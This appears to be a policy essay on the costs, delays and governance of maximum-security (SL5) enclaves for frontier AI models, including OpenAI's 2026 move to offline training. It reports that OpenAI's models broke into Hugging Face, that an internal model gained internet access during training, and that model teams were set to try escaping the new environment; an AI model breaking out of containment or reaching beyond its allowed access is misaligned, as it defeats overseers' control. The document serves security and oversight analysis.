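If 5% of a company's computing work needs the high-security tier, and secure capacity costs 60% more than ordinary capacity, the tier adds 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, to the company's computing costs. Securing everything would add 60%. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the added cost would be $300 million a year with the tier and $6 billion with everything secured.

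This assumes that the secure machines are as busy as the others. Suppose they work only 50% of the time, while ordinary machines work 80%. Each useful hour then costs 2.56 times as much as an ordinary one (1.6 × 80 ÷ 50). The added cost rises to 7.8% (0.05 × 1.56), or $780 million for the same company.

The next table varies these illustrative assumptions. Ordinary machines are busy 80% of the time in every row.

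| Share of work in the tier | Premium | Time the tier is busy | Cost of a useful hour (ordinary = 1) | Added to total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 80% | 1.60 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 2.56 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 60% | 25% | 5.12 | 20.6% |
| 5% | 150% | 50% | 4.00 | 15.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 2.56 | 31.2% |

A separate high-security tier saves a lot of money only if it is small or its machines are kept busy. A company that trains its best models inside the tier might need half its computing there. If those machines were busy only half the time, the tier would add 78% to the company's computing costs. Securing all of its computing would add 60%, as long as the single secure network could stay 80% busy.

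### Why secure machines sit idle

Large data centres stay busy because their users rarely all want machines at once. Suppose 100 teams each need one rack half of the time, at random. On average they need 50 racks, and 60 racks are enough more than 98% of the time. Those 60 racks are busy about 83% of the time.

Now suppose only four teams are allowed into the secure tier. They need two racks on average, but about 6% of the time all four teams need one at once. A company that never wants them to wait has to buy four racks, and on average two of those will be idle.

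A team using the secure tier can't rent more machines for a busy afternoon, as an ordinary team can, because a copy of the weights on a rented machine would be the easiest one to steal. Buying more secure machines for the next peak could take months.

Working hours make the problem worse, because if analysts use a facility for 40 hours a week, its machines are busy for at most 24% of the time. That is close to the 25% row in the table, where each useful hour costs more than five times as much as an ordinary one. Analysts could leave long jobs to run overnight, but they can't run queries in advance if they don't yet know what they will need to ask.

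The operator could fill idle hours with ordinary work that doesn't need the internet. If this raised use from 50% to 80%, the added cost in the main example would fall from 7.8% to 4.8%. But someone would have to screen that work and its data, and every extra program would give an intruder another possible way in.

Small facilities also spread their fixed costs over fewer machines. If ten guard posts cost a total of $5 million a year, that is $100 a year per accelerator at a site with 50,000 accelerators and $5,000 at a site with 1,000. A small site might manage with fewer posts, but it still needs round-the-clock cover, a vetted security team and people who can review code.

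Automated research would be the easiest work to schedule, because models can run experiments at night and at weekends, and researchers nearly always have more experiments to try. A large training run also keeps its machines busy for weeks. Idle capacity is therefore a bigger problem for a facility where models answer people's questions than for one used to develop new models, although the second needs far more machines.

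### How much slower research would be

The cost of slower research is harder to estimate. Researchers lose time because interactive coding is banned in weight enclaves and outside software has to be screened. They also have no web search, online code storage or coding assistants from other companies, so their employer has to run its own versions of the tools they miss most.

Repairs take longer too. Broken accelerators are usually easy to replace with spares, but a rare fault can stop a whole training run. If the manufacturer's engineer has to travel to the site and wait for an escort, 50,000 accelerators might stand idle for a day. At an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, that would cost $2.4 million.

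Even if only a small part of a project touches the weights, it can delay the rest. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times slower, then

new project time = old project time × (1 − f + f × k)

Suppose 10% of a project's work needs the weights. If that part takes three times as long, the whole project takes 1.2 times as long. If it takes ten times as long, the project takes 1.9 times as long. Researchers could reduce the delay by doing other work while they wait, but only if that work doesn't depend on the result.

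These delays matter a great deal in a race. A company whose projects take 1.2 times as long completes ten months' worth of research in a year, so it falls two months behind a rival working at full speed.

Protection against theft may not make up for those months of delay. Suppose the tier cuts the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points, and a theft would give a rival six months. On average, the tier then protects 0.9 months of the company's lead, less than half of the delay it causes. If a top-priority state operation is almost certain to succeed against an ordinary site, the tier might cut the chance of theft by 60 points and protect 3.6 months. If only the lead matters, SL5 is worth the delay only when the company faces a determined state or can keep the slowdown small. A developer might still accept a net loss of lead to prevent sabotage or to keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

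Dividing staff into groups that can't share information would slow research further. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme separation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that government clearances take too long for the AI industry. Thiergart wants new systems that borrow from government practice without copying it. It is still unclear whether such systems can be fast enough for AI companies and strict enough for SL5.

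### What happened when OpenAI went offline

OpenAI's changes in 2026 are useful evidence because the company made them during frontier research. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked the other workloads one by one.

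OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It moved its safety research to more secure environments first, and by 18 August a significant number of workloads still had to be moved.

On 20 September an internal model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This pause and the earlier one interrupted frontier training for about 25 days in under three months, although other research continued.

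On 23 October OpenAI explained its new approach in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models no longer have live internet access during training and instead search and browse a stored copy of the web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*).

Models can still use the stored copy to practise finding information, browsing and using web applications, according to 林's *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (2026). The copy may also make experiments easier to repeat, because its pages don't change between attempts. But OpenAI considers live access useful for teaching models to work on the web, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) notes. A stored copy can't show today's news or respond to a shop order that nobody anticipated when making it.

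Not long before OpenAI cut its AI training off from the internet, staff at AI companies had called isolating AI development in this way almost unworkable, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026). OpenAI's experience suggests that they were too pessimistic, at least about training. On 9 October, Anthropic similarly ended live internet access in its internal evaluations. If leading companies all accept the same restrictions, none falls behind the others because of them.

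SL5 would be much more disruptive than OpenAI's restriction, which applies only to the models, because an air gap would also cut researchers off from outside tools. OpenAI's computers also still have some outside connections, which the company needs to run and monitor experiments. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. The pauses also show the delay caused by changing a system in a hurry, which could be quite different from the delay caused by working in one that was isolated from the start.

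OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new environment. Constantin reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found real flaws, some in widely used open-source software, and OpenAI sent fixes to the affected projects. OpenAI expects future models to find more.

Such tests cost little compared with a delay in frontier research. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens cost $3 million. Engineers to confirm and fix each flaw are harder to hire, and the company needs to repeat the tests whenever it trains a more capable model.

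In August, OpenAI estimated that continuously monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though the figure varied substantially between workloads. At that rate, a job using 1,000 accelerators would need about 200 more. OpenAI already does this monitoring in its existing data centres, so it isn't part of the extra cost of an enclave. An air gap might allow lighter monitoring for escapes, but it wouldn't help detect a model secretly sabotaging research inside the enclave.

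### Why preparation takes years

OpenAI could restrict internet access within weeks because this mostly required changes to software and networks, but much of SL5 is physical. Chipmakers must add security features to accelerators before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory, so Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to write these features into their purchase contracts.

Buildings are almost as inflexible. The SL5 draft calls for builders to include radio shielding in the original construction wherever practicable. Adding it later would mean reaching every wall, moving pipes and cables, and probably switching off the machines. The ordinary data centre in the earlier example has $3 billion worth of computers that last five years. Switching them off for six months would waste $300 million of their useful life, on top of the cost of the building work.

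Dunton tells suppliers to expect six to 12 months or more of reviews, trials and integration tests before a data centre operator adopts a new security product as standard. The SL5 Task Force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months. Testing new equipment could take all of that time, so the company has to choose and test it beforehand.

The Task Force wants companies to have this option by 2028 or 2029. Suppose a company commits in January 2027 and needs two years for a building and three for a new chip. The building would be ready in January 2029 and the chip in January 2030. The company could meet the Task Force's date only if a chip maker had already started on the necessary features, or if the company accepted weaker chips at first.

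Models that need SL5 protection could arrive before it is in place. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Thiergart and colleagues, writing in March 2026, quoted a forecast from Anthropic's chief executive that points to 2027 or early 2028. If a company could start activating SL5 at the end of 2028 and took the full six months, it would finish in mid-2029, more than a year after early 2028. In August 2026, OpenAI already had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

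Company forecasts can be too optimistic, and if AI progress came two years later than these predict, the Task Force's schedule would look much better. But Thiergart thought in 2025 that work on SL5 was probably about three years late, and these forecasts give no reason to think the problem has gone away. AI may speed up some of the work. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, and models can already help verify software, but they can do little to shorten the months a factory needs to make a chip.

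### Preparing early or waiting

The main argument for waiting is that a company might build the wrong thing. The SL5 standard is still a preliminary draft, and its next version could change the requirements. If long-distance links turn out to be insecure, a company that has built several connected sites will have wasted much of the money it spent on them. New accelerators may need more power and cooling than a shielded rack from 2027 can provide. AI progress may also slow, and then nobody may need SL5 for years.

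But if the extra security turns out not to be needed, the building can still serve as an ordinary data centre. The company in the earlier example would lose only the $800 million it added to the cost of the building, because it wouldn't yet have bought the extra computers or hired the specialists. If being ready in time would save $8 billion compared with starting late, the $800 million would be worth spending as long as the chance of needing SL5 was more than 10%.

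A company can also prepare without finishing a facility. Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using them straight away, and argues that this wouldn't by itself slow AI progress. This is convincing for research on secure chips, which would also help ordinary data centres, but less so for staff. If a company vets 100 people and 15% leave each year, only about 61 will remain after three years, so it has to keep hiring and vetting for a facility it may never open.

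A sensible company would start with whatever takes longest and is least likely to go out of date. It could ask chip makers for better security features, buy a site with room for guards and fences, and design the building with space for larger pipes. It could buy accelerators and shielded racks shortly before it needs them. A single site would also be a safer first choice than several, because it avoids the unsettled question of long-distance links.

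RAND and Nevo both favour starting with prototypes. If the $8 billion site in the example had 50,000 accelerators, a prototype with 1,000 would cost about $160 million at the same price per accelerator, and somewhat more once fixed costs are included. Builders could learn from mistakes in the prototype before building the full-scale facility.

However, the prototypes in both proposals would only run finished models, so they wouldn't measure how much SL5 slows research. A company could measure that by putting a research team on an isolated network for several months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team outside. Anthropic's prototype environments are a step toward such an experiment. It needs neither new chips nor a shielded building, so companies could run it long before they have to decide whether to pay for either.

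## Who could provide such facilities and under what rules

A company can put one research team on an isolated network without anyone's permission. A full enclave needs an owner for the building, a way to vet staff and an outside party to check its security. An AI company, a cloud company or a government could provide one, and cloud companies already run isolated facilities for governments.

### Classified clouds

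Amazon runs separate cloud regions for the US government's Top Secret, Secret and sensitive but unclassified work. They are physically separate from its commercial cloud, according to Heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in these regions and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for AI and supercomputing, about 13 times the power of the 100-megawatt site in the earlier cost example. Construction is due to start in 2026. The planned capacity includes the unclassified region, so we can't tell from the total how much is for classified work.

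In June 2026 Amazon launched a Secret cloud for companies that do classified work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to Konkel's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). On the same day, the NNSA, which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced its own Amazon cloud for secret nuclear data (NNSA, 2026).

In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). DW describes both levels as approved for information up to Secret, though Breaking Defense (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a semi-official term. Breaking Defense also reports that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts.

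In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to AI companies, and the defence contractor Leidos announced another plan, an AI cloud for US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon inside data centres accredited as SCIFs. CoreWeave would supply the computing platform for training and inference, while Leidos would help with accreditation, lead the security design and deal with customers (CoreWeave, 2026). The companies gave no capacity or opening date, and the size will depend on agencies' needs and congressional funding. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) writes that the constraint is clearance, not the supply of chips.

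### Why a classified cloud may not protect the weights

A classified cloud protects the government's data, but a commercial model's weights usually exist elsewhere too. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that developers can offer models to federal agencies through approved clouds without applying the full set of controls to their own development systems. A thief who can't get into the Top Secret region can therefore try to steal the weights from the developer's training cluster.

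The copy inside the classified cloud may also lack important protections. SCIF accreditation covers the building, so it doesn't limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights or make an accelerator independent of its host. Impact Level 6 is only the starting point for the planned SL5 standard.

Classified clouds also have to do many different jobs. CoreWeave and Leidos want to offer training, fine-tuning and cyber exercises, and to connect the central cloud to forces in the field. An army would find this useful, but Comer and Young recommend removing every feature a secure facility can do without. Any field site that ran a model locally would also need its own copy of the weights.

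IAPS warns that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, November 2026) reported an intrusion into Cloud One, which combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. One of its applications collates air defence data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything. Leidos has been the main contractor since 2025, but the hackers may have got in before then.

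The Air Force breach is weak evidence about Top Secret clouds, because Stone and Satter don't describe Cloud One as classified. A Top Secret region probably protects weights much better than an ordinary data centre. To approach SL5, its operator would have to add the missing controls, and the developer would have to delete every other copy of the weights or protect it equally well.

### Three possible providers

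| Provider | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI company, for its own models | Can fit the security to its research and keep every copy in one place | Can't vet staff against intelligence files, and may spend too little |
| Cloud company, for many customers | Can spread fixed costs and keep machines busy | Puts several companies' models behind one operator |
| Government | Can vet staff thoroughly and pay for benefits to the public | Gains power over the models, and may be slow to give users new tools |

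An AI company is the natural provider of a facility for automated research, because this work involves training, experiments and constant software changes. A company that rents its computers still depends on a cloud company for the building and repairs.

A shared facility would leave fewer machines idle. In the earlier example, a company with four teams bought four racks, half of them idle on average. Ten such companies would need 40 racks. If all 40 teams shared, 26 racks would be enough about 98% of the time and would be busy about 77% of the time. But the companies are rivals, so each would want proof that the others couldn't read its weights. A spy who recruited the right technician might also get access to ten companies' models instead of one.

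Governments have the best access to intelligence about spies, but their users may get less out of the models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous US official who said they could do four hours of work on government systems in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The military's GenAI.mil platform didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The time saving is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is unclassified, but an enclave would restrict many of the same features.

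### Why companies may spend too little

Mitch and colleagues give the case for leaving security to AI companies. Leading developers have money and expertise and want to protect their intellectual property, and several have published security plans.

However, much of the harm from a theft falls on people other than the developer, so a developer can save money by leaving a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre, as in the earlier example. IAPS counts damage to national security and to competitors among the harms that private firms don't fully bear.

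Competition can keep a company from buying security even when its own savings would exceed the cost. Suppose strong security costs each of two rivals $1 billion a year and reduces each company's own expected losses by $1.5 billion. If both adopt it, each gains $0.5 billion. If only one does, the security slows it down, and it loses $1 billion in sales to its rival. It ends up $0.5 billion worse off than if neither had adopted the security, and its rival ends up $1 billion better off. Each company does better without the security whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and both forgo the $0.5 billion gain.

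A rule for both companies would solve this problem, apart from any benefit to the public. But a US rule wouldn't bind developers in China, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give foreign competitors an advantage. Public funding avoids this disadvantage because it can pay for security without raising American companies' costs.

### Proposals for public support

Nevo makes the most ambitious proposal, a two- to three-year programme that the White House would coordinate across the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and others. Officials would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing site. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would then fund small prototypes for inference, followed by full-scale facilities. The government would own these, but private partners would help run them, as they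 do at the national laboratories.

The programme would also address two problems that AI companies can't easily solve themselves. The first is that protected chips are vulnerable to people with physical access to them. The government has anti-tamper technology that it hasn't always shared, and Nevo wants agencies to license or release what they can. The second is that nobody can yet show that a site has reached SL5. To test this, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' login details. These tests would be much more realistic than any a commercial security firm can offer.

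IAPS's proposals are cheaper. Governments would develop a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with current best practice and later adding defences against attacks by states. They could then require it in contracts and export licences, and companies could use it to prove their security to investors and insurers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would add two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains.

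IAPS also recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of its 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A company can't reliably rule out a foreign government's involvement without the intelligence that governments hold, so this recommendation is worth adopting even if nobody builds an enclave.

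The Foundation for American Innovation identifies gaps that a security standard for AI training would have to fill. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic entering or leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators, often too fast to inspect. Existing standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Engineers treat these as backups, but a thief can use one as a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems and planning for theft or sabotage, since stopping a suspicious training run wastes expensive computing time.

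### What NIST has drafted

The US government has begun work on the standards that the White House's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025. As a first step, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies threats that this guidance doesn't fully cover.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend guarding the gateway that receives users' requests and logging requests and answers. Every user, device and program should continuously prove its identity, on the assumption that an intruder is already inside. They also recommend confidential computing and human approval for critical steps, such as putting a new model into service. Training jobs should be able to recover from hardware failures without restarting, and designers should include security from the beginning.

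These are sensible precautions for any AI data centre, but they fall well short of SL5. Guo and Tomlinson list state-sponsored attackers among the threats but don't say how strong an attacker the defences should stop. They say some high-security sites may limit the speed of outgoing data, but they don't suggest a limit. Their draft also leaves out the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, staff and supply chain, which NIST plans to cover in a related project. SL4 and SL5 differ from the lower levels largely in those areas.

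Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the final version may be included in government contracts, as NIST's general catalogue of controls was. NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so the final version wouldn't automatically cover classified clouds.

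### Four ways to enforce a standard

A standard has little effect if companies can ignore it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical factories and health records, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security field. They propose four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are their judgements.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Likely security | Burden on industry |
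|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforced by a government agency | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

Experience with older regimes suggests that all of these approaches need outside inspectors. The US health department at first mostly trusted organisations to assess their own protection of patients' records, but found widespread failures when it audited a sample. The Pentagon had a similar experience with contractors, some of which lacked even multifactor authentication. This is a strong argument against letting a company's own security officer certify an SL5 site, as the current draft standard does.

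In the version enforced by law, models trained with more than 10^26 operations are high risk, and those trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 are medium risk. Training compute is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take an eighth as many in two years, and an equally capable model will then fall into the medium tier.

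Fines might not be enough either. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping them at around 2% of yearly revenue, which is $400 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. In the earlier cost example, a high-security tier that was busy half the time added $780 million a year, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment would be a much stronger incentive.

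Even this law would aim only for SL3 and SL4. The federal-use scheme's top tier requires the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. If the government applied that requirement today, probably no frontier developer would qualify, and agencies would have to stop using frontier models for classified work or grant exceptions for years. A more practical rule would require SL3 or SL4 now and set a date for SL5 once a prototype has withstood serious attacks.

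The industry body would be quicker to set up because it needs no new law, and its members know what works in practice. But a company could leave if the rules became expensive. Mitch and colleagues note that the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards both depend on government-authorised powers that AI companies lack.

### Who controls a model inside a government system

None of these rules determines who may decide how a protected model is used. Anthropic's models were already widely used on military systems when the company and the Pentagon disagreed about this. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict uses associated with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

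By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters. Later that month a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

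An enclave would make this kind of dispute harder to avoid, because whoever holds the key to the weights can decide whether the model runs. If the developer holds it, a private company could switch off a military system during an operation. If the government holds it, the developer can't see what happens on the isolated network, so its restrictions on use depend on the contract and on what the model refuses to do.

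Splitting the key between the two sides would let either one block the other from starting the model. A third holder, such as an independent inspector, could break the tie if any two of the three parts were enough to start it. Who appoints the inspector would still need to be decided.

Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. With eight suppliers, the military is safer if one falls behind or withdraws, but each supplier has less power to insist on limits.

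Critics can argue that government-owned enclaves would concentrate too much power by giving officials physical control of the strongest models. But governments already have great power over private facilities, as the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models showed. Leaving the models with a few companies also concentrates power, and voters can't remove those companies' leaders. These points weaken the objection but don't justify putting every leading model in one government building. Several sites with different operators would be safer, although they would cost more and create more places to attack.

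### Scrutiny and access

Closed facilities would also make it harder for outsiders to discover mistakes or abuse. After the Cloud One breach, the Air Force refused to discuss specific systems, and the public learned of the intrusion from anonymous sources. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reports on the reaction. If a similar breach happened in an enclave, the operator could cite security as a reason not to disclose it.

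Outsiders can still test a protected model without copying it, as Trask and colleagues showed with private safety questions. Mitch and colleagues also suggest legal protection for whistleblowers and a yearly public report on security failings that doesn't name companies. These measures would help people learn whether a model is dangerous and whether the building is secure. People would learn much less about how a government uses the model, which only an inspector with access to classified records could check.

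Expensive rules also favour large companies. A fixed security cost of $50 million is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 50% for one that earns $100 million. According to Mitch and colleagues, many small firms already find the rules for handling classified information a serious barrier to government work. A regulator can exempt developers of less dangerous models, but a stolen model is equally harmful whatever the size of its developer. For a small company with a dangerous model, renting space in a shared or subsidised facility makes more sense than an exemption.

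The objection that enclaves would shut out academic researchers and smaller countries is harder to answer. Nevo would admit only vetted people needed to operate the facility, so outside researchers would have to send in experiments for staff to run. This could work for a fixed set of tests but would be very slow for exploratory research.

A smaller country could ask to host an enclave, but this would add another copy of the weights in a place the developer might not trust. Using terminals connected to a foreign enclave would avoid the extra copy, but nobody has yet shown that long-distance links can be secured against states. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many AI data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable, so Western governments have their own reason to help some of the host countries improve security. In the meantime, a country without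 an enclave can still run open-weight models.
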